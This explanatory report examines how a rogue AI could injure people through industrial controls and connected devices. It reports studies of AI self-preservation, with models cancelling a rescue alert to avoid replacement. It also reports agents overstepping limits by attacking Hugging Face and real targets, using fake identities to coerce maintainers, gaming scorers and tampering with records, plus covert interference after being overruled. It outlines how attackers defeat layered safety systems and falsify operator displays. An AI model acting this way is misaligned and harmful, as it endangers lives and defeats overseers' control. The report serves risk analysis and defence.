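# How a Rogue AI Could Physically Injure People Through Connected Infrastructure and Devices

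## How a computer command becomes a physical injury

A rogue AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and operators did not authorise and that they no longer reliably control. Because it runs on servers, it could injure someone only through equipment that computers already control, such as the pumps of a waterworks, a heating boiler, a drone, a car or a hospital's power supply. An attack route is the whole path from a computer command, through a device or utility, to an injured person. Some routes are much more dangerous than others, mostly because of differences in the safeguards engineers have placed between the command and the person. Most of the evidence about these routes comes from attacks by humans, accidents and laboratory tests.

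A person who uses an AI system as a weapon is a different case, because the aim is the person's own. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper on hijacked robots, lists hostile states, organised groups and individuals as possible users of AI in this way. It separately mentions a "rogue AGI agent" that would itself be the adversary (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can). An accident is also different, because the AI system is doing the job its operators gave it, but doing it badly. For example, a system that runs the heating of an office block might rely on a broken thermometer and overheat a room.

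The difference between an attack by a person, an accident and a rogue AI matters most for how an incident ends. Police can arrest a person, and an operator who notices an accident can switch the system off without resistance. A rogue AI might continue after its operators had withdrawn permission. Once a command reaches the machinery, the three cases look alike, because a valve moves the same way whoever sent the command. Attacks by people are therefore good evidence of how machinery can injure people after it receives a command, but much weaker evidence of an AI system's motives or persistence.

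### The machinery

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical equipment operational technology, or OT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, applies the term to building automation, transport systems and electronic door locks as well as factories and utilities.

For example, a sensor in the tank that fills a farm's water troughs measures the depth and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. The PLC compares the reading with two marks that a programmer has set. It starts the pump when the water is below the lower mark and stops it when the water reaches the upper mark. It then reads the sensor again, and the process repeats without any action from the farmer. NIST calls this a control loop and says each cycle can take from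 milliseconds to minutes.

With forty tanks spread over a district, the farmer would want to see them all from one desk. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is software that lets operators monitor and control equipment at a distance. A central server collects readings from each PLC at intervals, perhaps every few seconds or every minute, and displays the levels on a screen. The server also sends the operator's commands to the PLCs, so the operator can move the marks or start a pump manually from the desk.

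Now suppose an intruder turns one pump on and leaves it on. The tank fills past its upper mark, water runs down an overflow pipe into a ditch, and the farmer loses some water and electricity. Nobody gets hurt, partly because the tank holds only water and partly because software doesn't control the overflow pipe. A float switch that cuts the pump's power when the tank is full would save the water too. Such a switch is a safety interlock, an often mechanical device that prevents a dangerous state regardless of what the control software commands. Fail-safe equipment goes into its least dangerous state when a fault occurs. For example, a spring can open the pump's power switch, stopping the pump, if the control signal disappears. The least dangerous state depends on what the equipment is for, so a pump that fills troughs can safely stop, but one that supplies fire hydrants may need to keep running.

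Older OT was also protected by being obscure and isolated. It ran on specialised hardware with its own protocols and had few connections to outside networks. According to NIST, owners have since adopted ordinary network technology for remote access and for links to the office, which leaves the equipment much less isolated. The equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and owners may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead to update its software.

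### Five conditions

Every attack route has to meet five conditions before anyone is hurt.

1. The attacker gains access to a system that can reach the equipment.
2. The attacker gains control of the equipment, meaning the ability to produce a chosen physical effect and not merely to send it messages.
3. The safeguards fail, whether by chance or because the attacker has disabled them.
4. A person is exposed, close enough to the hazard or dependent enough on the service to come to harm.
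5. Nobody intervenes in time by some means outside the planned safeguards, such as clearing the building or cutting the power at the wall.

Access to an industrial system is different from control of it, though news reports of "hacked" utilities often confuse the two. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, published by Help Net Security in August 2026, reviewed security company Kaspersky's roundup of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of that year. Most were ordinary office intrusions. The article argues that the outcome of the few that reached machinery depended on whether the attacker understood the equipment well enough to break it. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will cause damage takes an engineer's training. The article adds that language models may be starting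 to supply that knowledge, though settling that claim requires test results.

### The timing rule

The response window is the time between the start of a dangerous malfunction and the first injury. Defenders prevent the injury if

detection time + stopping time < response window.

Both times are counted from the malfunction. Detection includes the minutes an operator spends doubting the alarm, and stopping lasts until the hazard is gone. Engineers use a measure similar to the response window, called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, published by the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, follows an international standard in defining it as the time from the failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. The two measures differ when the hazardous event hurts no one at first. If a vessel bursts in an empty room, the process safety time has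 ended but the response window is still open.

In a hypothetical example of this rule, a false command opens the steam valve on a food factory's cooking vessel too far. If nobody intervenes, the vessel will burst beside a worker after 12 minutes. An alarm sounds at minute 3. The operator takes 4 minutes to believe the alarm and find the cause, then 3 more to walk to a hand valve and close it. The operator finishes at minute 10, two minutes before the vessel would have burst, so the worker is unhurt.

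If the same intruder also falsifies the pressure reading, the screen looks normal and no alarm sounds. A worker hears the vessel straining at minute 10. The walk to the hand valve still takes 3 minutes, so the worker arrives at minute 13, one minute after the vessel bursts. Only the detection time differs from the earlier case. Help Net Security reports that the FBI traced manipulated data on real operators' displays to a campaign against US government, water and energy sites that has been under way since at least March 2026.

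An interlock with its own pressure sensor does better than either operator. It might detect the rise at minute 4 and shut off the steam within seconds. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, a briefing note for safety engineers, Dearden (2022) records a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond in less than half the process safety time, which here would be under 6 minutes. Dearden treats the half as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate, so it has no special authority, but a design that uses 10 of its 12 minutes leaves little margin if the operator walks slowly.

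Operators can isolate equipment, which means cutting it off from outside networks while it keeps working, or switch to manual operation, which means running it by hand without its remote or automatic controls. Isolation stops further false commands, but someone still has to close a valve that an earlier command opened.

### Layers of protection

Safety engineers rarely rely on a single barrier. The steam vessel in the hypothetical factory has an alarm that calls an operator, an interlock that shuts off the steam, and a relief valve that vents steam outdoors. A spring holds the valve closed until the pressure alone pushes it open. Each barrier can prevent the burst if the others fail, so engineers call them independent protection layers.

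The alarm and the operator count as one layer of protection, since neither prevents anything without the other. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says a basic alarm of this kind and the operator's response can together cut the risk by a factor of up to 10. HSE's guidance on *Control systems* says an operator typically has a one in ten chance of failing to act correctly, even in a well-designed system.

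Engineers estimate the remaining risk with layer of protection analysis, which combines how often the initiating fault occurs with each layer's probability of failing when needed. AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, lists the attributes a layer needs to be counted in the calculation, including independence and access security. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the British regulator's research arm, states that each layer must be independent of every other layer and of the ordinary control system for each initiating event. If the alarm and the interlock read the same pressure sensor, one broken sensor disables both, so the two layers in the factory's drawings count as only one.

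### Why the low figure misleads

The probability of an injury is the product of the probabilities of the five conditions, which are the probability of access, times the probability of control given access, times the probability that the safeguards fail given control, and so on. The numbers that follow are invented. An attacker gains access in 20 per cent of attempts and then gains control in 10 per cent of those. The factory's three layers each fail one time in ten, so all three fail one time in a thousand. A worker is near the vessel 30 per cent of the time, and improvised help comes too late in half of all cases.

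0.2 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.000003

That is 3 injuries per million attempts, and a manager might reasonably turn to other worries.

The multiplication is correct, but the one-in-a-thousand figure is weak because it assumes that each layer fails independently. Records of worn sensors and tired operators support that assumption for breakdowns, but an intruder can choose to make several layers fail together. Suppose that in a quarter of the cases where an intruder controls the steam valve, the same access also lets them disable the alarm and the interlock. The relief valve, which has no network connection, would still work nine times in ten. If the factory had replaced it with a software-controlled vent on the same network, the intruder could disable that as well.

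| Invented case | All safeguards fail, given control | Injuries per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer fails separately | 0.001 | 3 |
| One intrusion can disable alarm and interlock; relief valve is mechanical | about 0.026 | about 77 |
| One intrusion can disable all three layers | about 0.25 | about 750 |

Engineers call this common-cause failure. The factory has three safeguards in both the first row and the last, but common-cause failure makes the risk about 250 times higher in the last. Adding a fourth safeguard on the same network would barely change that figure. Designers of SCADA systems usually build in spare components, but NIST says this redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

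The error grows when the attack is repeated. If an attacker tried 1,000 such factories, the first row would give about a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one injury, and the last row about 53 per cent. Both figures assume that the outcomes at different factories are independent, which is not quite true of factories that buy the same controllers.

### The Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders installed malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety instrumented system of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Refineries and chemical works often have such a system, which is similar to an interlock. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. The intruders were people, and the US government has attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute.

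Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the sequence from public reports. The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. In early June, one safety controller shut down and halted the refinery. Engineers attributed the shutdown to a mechanical fault, and production resumed after a week. According to a 2019 investigation by the energy trade outlet E&E News, specialists from the controller's manufacturer, Schneider Electric, tested the unit on site and in the laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The intruders kept their access for another two months.

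On the evening of 4 August, six safety controllers began an emergency shutdown. Engineers in the control room had noticed nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. The refinery was idle for 10 days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, but had no physical damage.

The attackers' own errors set off the shutdown. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that bugs in the software led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Idaho National Laboratory adds that a validation check between redundant processors had failed. The fail-safe design worked as intended, since controllers that cannot agree stop the process without waiting for a human. This offers limited reassurance, however, because a more careful programmer might not have triggered the check.

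The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises an indictment alleging that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety system from working while it appeared to run normally. No court has tested that allegation. Triton would not have hurt anyone by itself, because a disabled safety system leads to harm only when the process becomes dangerous. But E&E News reports that investigators concluded the intruders had also breached the ordinary control system. The intrusion had thus reached both the equipment that could make the process dangerous and the equipment meant to prevent harm if it did, as in the lower rows of the table.

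The intruders had met the first of the five conditions and come close to meeting the second, but the plant was saved because the third was not met. People did poorly at detecting the intrusion, although they had far more time than the timing rule normally allows. The rule counts from the malfunction, usually in minutes or hours, but these intruders were in the network for at least 90 days before the August shutdown. Idaho National Laboratory judges that 14 traces of their activity in that period were more likely than usual to be noticed. If investigators had recognised the June shutdown as an attack, the danger would have ended before any response window opened.

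Unlike a worn part, an attacker can also study the last attempt, which failure rates taken from maintenance records don't account for. According to the FBI, the intruders later broke into a file server again to learn how the plant had responded.

The FBI advises owners to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and let data out only through one-way gateways. Each measure makes it harder for one intrusion to defeat several layers. Some newer plants instead use integrated designs, which NIST describes as exchanging information between the safety system and the ordinary control system. These designs must meet the same safety standard as separate systems, but they connect two layers that older plants kept physically apart.

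## Whether an AI system would set out to injure people

Besides the five conditions an attacker needs, a rogue AI would need a reason to hurt people, or at least no reason to avoid it. "Motive" here means the outcome the AI's behaviour steers towards, whether or not the AI has feelings.

Arguments about motive usually start from a harmless goal. Suppose a university tells an AI system to prove as many theorems as it can, and an engineer plans to switch it off. If the system pursues its goal without limit, it has a reason to stop the engineer, because it can't prove theorems once it is off. It has this reason even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It might injure the engineer, or threaten to cut a town's power unless the university leaves it running. It could also hurt people through indifference. More computers would let it prove more theorems, so it might divert a district's electricity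 to its own servers without taking account of the people who need that electricity for heating or medical equipment.

### Exposure, dependence and force

Sceptics reply that an attack would expose the AI. An attack on the engineer would give colleagues an urgent reason to shut it down, so a calculating system would do better to behave well. People who take the danger seriously accept much of this but conclude that a capable system would cooperate until it could no longer lose. An attack would also expose the AI only if people recognised it as an attack. At Petro Rabigh, engineers blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical fault while the intruders were still in the network. An injury from a failed boiler would look even more like an accident.

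A second objection is that AI depends on people to supply its servers with electricity, cooling and spare parts. A system that killed the staff of its power station would soon stop running. Those who fear extermination answer that the AI would first help automate the economy, which its owners would welcome because it made money, and would attack only when robots could run the power stations and chip factories. Sceptics doubt that robots could keep such long supply chains running. Either way, dependence protects the workforce as a whole, not any particular person. The theorem prover could kill the engineer with the off switch and still have others to maintain the grid. Dependence is even less of an obstacle to coercion, since people can keep working under threat.

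States also hold far more physical force than any computer program. Sceptics argue that no government would let a rival power grow on its territory, and that an AI could not assemble an army unnoticed. A common reply is that a chess novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. This comparison assumes that the two sides start out equal, which is part of what is in dispute. An AI on a rented server would start with almost no physical force. The comparison better fits a future system that already runs much of the economy. But armies mostly deter attackers or destroy them afterwards, so they would not protect the first people an AI injured. They also need a target, and a program with copies in several countries has no single location to attack.

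These replies are persuasive against the claim that an AI system would wage war on humanity, which most of them address. They are less persuasive about a few injuries in one town, which would take far less power and whose cause might never be discovered. They also apply only to a system that plans ahead and judges its own position correctly. A system that ignores how its actions affect people has no plan of attack to abandon, so the points about exposure, dependence and force barely weaken the argument from indifference.

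### The emergency-alert experiment

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested a version of the engineer's predicament in 2025. Its experiment, *Agentic Misalignment*, placed 16 language models from several developers in a fictional company as AI agents, which can use tools such as email and take many steps without a person approving each one. Misalignment is a conflict between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Anthropic mostly tested whether the models would blackmail someone or leak secrets, but in one scenario the model could let a man die.

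Willison's blog post *Agentic Misalignment* describes the experiment's design. The model had instructions to promote American interests and had information that an executive was about to replace it with a model that had different goals. The executive then became trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic system had alerted the emergency services, and the model had a tool to cancel the alert. Cancelling it would cause the executive's death and prevent the replacement.

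The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model. They also ran a control version that removed any reason to want the executive dead, and they excluded every model that cancelled more than 1 per cent of the alerts in that version. A model that cancels alerts for no reason is also dangerous, but researchers can infer little about motive from its results. The published chart covers ten models.

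| Model | Developer | Alerts cancelled in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | Anthropic | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 90 |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | OpenAI | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 0 |

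In one of its seven cancellations, GPT-4.5 wrote that it had to prevent the rescue because nobody else at the company would carry out the replacement. This is almost exactly the argument about the engineer and the off switch. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the alert, so the table doesn't support a LawAI commentary's general conclusion that there is virtually nothing current models will firmly refuse to do when their own continuation or goals are at stake. The risk also didn't fall steadily as models improved. Successive versions of Claude Sonnet cancelled the alert 93 times, then never, then 22 times.

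The setting was also very artificial. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Anthropic called it "extremely contrived" and acknowledged forcing the models to choose between failure and harm. An agent in a real company could object to its replacement or write to another manager. Willison quotes another of the researchers' concerns, that the prompts put all the important facts side by side. A model might use the cancelling tool just because the story had supplied one. The experiment tested only what a model would choose when given a victim who was already in danger and the access and control that a rogue AI would have to obtain for itself.

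In the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real. This is some evidence against the idea that the models cancelled the alert because they recognised a test in which nobody could die. But Anthropic's result concerns one model and a lesser harm, so it may not carry over to the alert.

### Results on newer models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the misbehaviour to a gap in Claude 4's training. Anthropic had taught the model how to behave almost entirely through chat conversations, which gave it little guidance for situations where it controlled tools. Kutasov and colleagues argue that in those situations it fell back on patterns in its original training text, including science fiction about badly behaved machines. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had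 a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the model was continuing a dramatic story and had no settled wish to survive, but a model that acts out such a story while connected to a real alert system could still kill someone.

They also tried training the AI on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, but this lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that included the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on Anthropic's agentic misalignment evaluation.

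An outside replication also found a large improvement. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and recorded no harmful action in any of 16 test conditions. Some of the blackmail runs ended before the model had finished, though its reasoning up to that point rejected blackmail. The paper cautions that a real test will need harder and less public scenarios.

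None of these results shows how newer models would treat the trapped executive. The percentages from Kutasov and colleagues are averages across three other tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. A model that fails rarely can also get a perfect score. If it cancelled one alert in 1,000, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of cancelling none in 100 runs.

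Good conduct may not survive later training either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught an open model from OpenAI to follow written rules that included avoiding harm. With two of the three versions of the rules, the trained model took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering certain harmful requests. The rule-trained models learned to do so nearly as well as the original, and 92 per cent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original. The experiment used one small model, but it shows that an AI system can keep its rules and still reason that they do not apply.

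In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, managers at an AI company had overruled an agent's ethical objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. Eleven other models interfered secretly in only one of 220 runs combined, although many intervened openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures. Gemini acted against its operators for what it presented as an ethical reason, so a system can defy people without being hostile to them.

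They also describe a real case of attempted coercion. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the decision. The attack threatened his reputation rather than his body, but the agent was pressuring a person to get past a refusal, as expected from the coercion argument.

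### What agents did without authorisation in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Each agent was taking a hacking test that required it to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of text called a flag. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of these tasks were impossible.

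Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them gathered on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within hours they could work out the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject improperly obtained flags. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was using no such scorer, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

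The agents took over servers and obtained private datasets and database records, but the investigators describe no physical injury. Harming Hugging Face or its users did not help the agents achieve their aim, so the attack is weak evidence that they were hostile.

The attack is better evidence of disregard for limits. The agents recognised that it was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat. They also tended to help other agents, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. This does not fit well with the idea of an AI that puts its own survival first. A researcher suggested the simpler explanation that the agents had been trained to work with other agents.

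Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, so this incident does not show whether a danger to life would have stopped them. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, to analyse the transcripts, and they worry that its summaries may be too charitable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators, writing personally, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

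The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported another case in August. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The agents also had access to the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

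In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, physical or otherwise, although it says that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances and that in several cases only an alert human prevented a worse outcome.

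AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a hard task. Faulty instructions sometimes led the agents to believe that they could not succeed within the rules, but in some runs they misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately. AISI cannot yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real. This uncertainty is serious for physical equipment, because an agent that mistook a working pump for a simulated one could injure someone without being willing to. Khursheed and colleagues cite a similar incident involving computers, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated.

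### Intended injury and injury as a by-product

An AI system might injure someone as a means to its goal or as a by-product of pursuing it. If the victim escaped unharmed, the system would have a reason to try again only if the injury served its goal. In Anthropic's scenario, a rescued executive could still have replaced the model, so the death was a means to an end. At Hugging Face, the agents would have lost nothing if their attack had harmed nobody.

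AISI describes the deception in its incident as a by-product of pursuing the task, because nobody had told the agent to deceive. By the escape test, however, the deception was deliberate, because the plan could work only if the maintainer believed the fake identities. Any damage to the software's users would have been incidental. An agent can therefore intend one wrong and be indifferent to a worse one that follows from it. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

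Whether an AI intends harm affects how well safeguards work. An AI that intended to burst the steam vessel in the hypothetical factory would have a reason to disable the alarm and the interlock together. An agent that opened the steam valve while looking for a password would not, so the safeguards would be more likely to fail independently. But even an agent that intends no harm has a reason to disable a safeguard that blocks its task. The agents at OpenAI did not object to record-keeping, yet some of them tampered with their own records because they thought an honest record would keep them from getting a passing score.

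An AI system can also leave someone to die because it is following a person's orders. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested 16 models as message monitors at a fictional company. An employee who had discovered fraud wrote that he was bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive, who had apparently attacked him, ordered the model to delete the employee's messages. The model deleted incriminating messages in 105 of 160 runs and tried to get help in only 16, ten of them with GPT-5.2. This was misuse rather than rogue behaviour, since the models were carrying out a criminal's orders, but it shows that an AI can put an instruction ahead of a person's life even when it has no stake in the outcome.

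An AI agent that a state uses as a hacking weapon could become a rogue AI. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency and Cyber Command, describes a government that has broken into systems essential to another country's food and water. If the government then lost control of an AI agent in those systems, the agent could cause an outage that the government never ordered. The agent would not have to break in itself, because human hackers would already have gained access to the systems and perhaps control of them. It could cause the outage without any hostile motive if it kept pursuing a task after its operators wanted it to stop.

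Nakasone says governments have a reason to hold back from cyberattacks because they know the United States might respond outside cyberspace. That threat of retaliation does not restrain an AI that has escaped a government's control. It could even add to the danger, because the victim might mistake an outage caused by the AI for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Axios interviewed seven former officials and security experts about future risks, and they tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worried in particular about AI that both carries out attacks and detects them, because leaders might then order a military response based on a machine's report.

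## What AI systems can do against industrial controls

An AI system that aimed to hurt people, or acted without regard for their safety, would need to gain access to industrial equipment and control it. During 2026, researchers measured both abilities on simulated networks and in a laboratory factory, and human attackers used commercial AI models against a real water utility and real controllers. People chose the targets or set the objectives in all of these cases, and none involved a rogue AI, so the evidence concerns what the models can do under human direction.

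### The Cooling Tower range

AISI, the British institute that reported the 19 unauthorised actions by agents, tests attacks on industrial control systems in a cyber range called Cooling Tower. In the seven-step simulated attack, an agent starts with access to an ordinary computer network and must get through it to reach the control system.

Early results were poor. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. On Cooling Tower, the newest of them averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three. The models did better on AISI's other range, The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The best run there completed 22 steps.

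Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it could not finish Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the sections involving ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed on the IT steps.

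In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. No model had completed both ranges before. The two versions shared a name, which caused some confusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes an early internal version from the much stronger one that Anthropic released to selected organisations. A safety case based on a model's failure in April could therefore have been out of date by May.

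Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Even a modest rate is worrying if an agent can keep trying. At 30 per cent per attempt, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

An attacker might not get five attempts at a real plant. AISI's ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents are not penalised for setting off alerts. In a real control room, someone might disconnect the network after the first alert. AISI says it cannot be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active defences to future ranges.

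In another respect, the ranges may understate the danger. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens had improved the earlier models' results by up to 59 per cent. Using more tokens takes no technical skill, but it does take computing power, which a rogue AI would have to obtain for itself.

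AISI also tracks the length of the longest hacking tasks at which models succeed at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded the trend. Because the tasks are self-contained hacking exercises, the trend is more relevant to the IT steps that stopped GPT-5.5 and the early Mythos Preview than to machinery.

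### A laboratory factory

A simulated controller can't show how real equipment responds. Booz Allen, a US government contractor that also sells cybersecurity services, tested frontier models (the most capable available) on physical equipment in its Virginia laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a mock manufacturing plant with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The researchers told the models the network's boundaries but gave them no engineering documents or guidance about OT.

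The models met all eight attack objectives. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it. A person had to approve any physical action first, so the test shows that the models could reach the point of requesting approval, but it does not show an AI system moving machinery without permission. Help Net Security reports the objectives met but not a success rate over repeated runs, so the results cannot be compared directly with those from Cooling Tower.

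In the laboratory, firewalls and separate network zones slowed the models, and monitoring software flagged some of their activity. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. But the models often found a way around these defences. They relied mostly on default passwords and the equipment's ordinary functions, so changing those passwords would have made the equipment harder to attack.

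In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the zone that contained the controls. No machine had malfunctioned yet, so this was a warning period rather than a response window. At Petro Rabigh, the warning period lasted at least 90 days, and nobody recognised the intrusion in that time. A plant that checks its security logs every morning would learn of a 16-minute intrusion the next day.

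The laboratory also had a common-cause failure, because a model could reach 14 devices from a single server, including every PLC it had found. It identified a way to send those controllers real commands while falsifying the operators' screens. In the hypothetical food factory, that combination delayed the operator's response until after the vessel had burst. Nothing in the account suggests that a model got past a relief valve or another mechanical safeguard, which would have been a much harder test.

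### Human attackers who used AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area. The cybersecurity company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's material in late February. Dragos, which specialises in operational technology (OT) security, then helped investigate, as ProcessOnline's *Adversaries leveraging public AI tools to target OT systems* (2026) explains.

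The attacker used AI models for most of the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* reports that Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the malicious software and helped to run it. Claude also read manufacturers' documents about the utility's SCADA system. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote results in Spanish. Dragos examined 350 files and other traces, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. OpenAI confirmed that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise stolen material, and said it had banned the accounts involved.

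The attacker was looking for data to steal and had no plan to attack the water supply. Without being asked, Claude identified a gateway, a computer that connects the office network to industrial equipment, as an important target. The attacker then told Claude to break into it. Claude's identification of the gateway is the most relevant part of the case because a rogue AI would not need a person to decide to attack.

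The attempt on the gateway failed because the utility had reasonably good passwords. According to Help Net Security, Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind it. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the models didn't invent new ways of attacking industrial systems but made existing methods much faster to use. The attack on the equipment stopped at the first condition, access, so we can't tell from this case whether Claude could have operated the pumps. The intrusion also ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it is a poor guide to what later models could do against the same passwords.

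By August, US officials were warning that attackers were using AI to write code against the Siemens S7 series, a widely installed family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The warning came in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy (DOE) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The main targets are in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies judge that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such code.

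*U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, describes activity that has so far mostly consisted of reconnaissance and testing in preparation for an attack, rather than confirmed destructive attacks. Still, the agencies list safety incidents among the possible effects, because a person who controls a PLC might interfere with interlocks or emergency shutdown systems. Several physical disruptions occurred in 2026. Help Net Security reports attacks on water utilities in at least seven US states and one that stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days. No one has publicly attributed these attacks to AI. A July attack on 30 Minnesota water systems showed signs of Iranian involvement, according to TechRadar.

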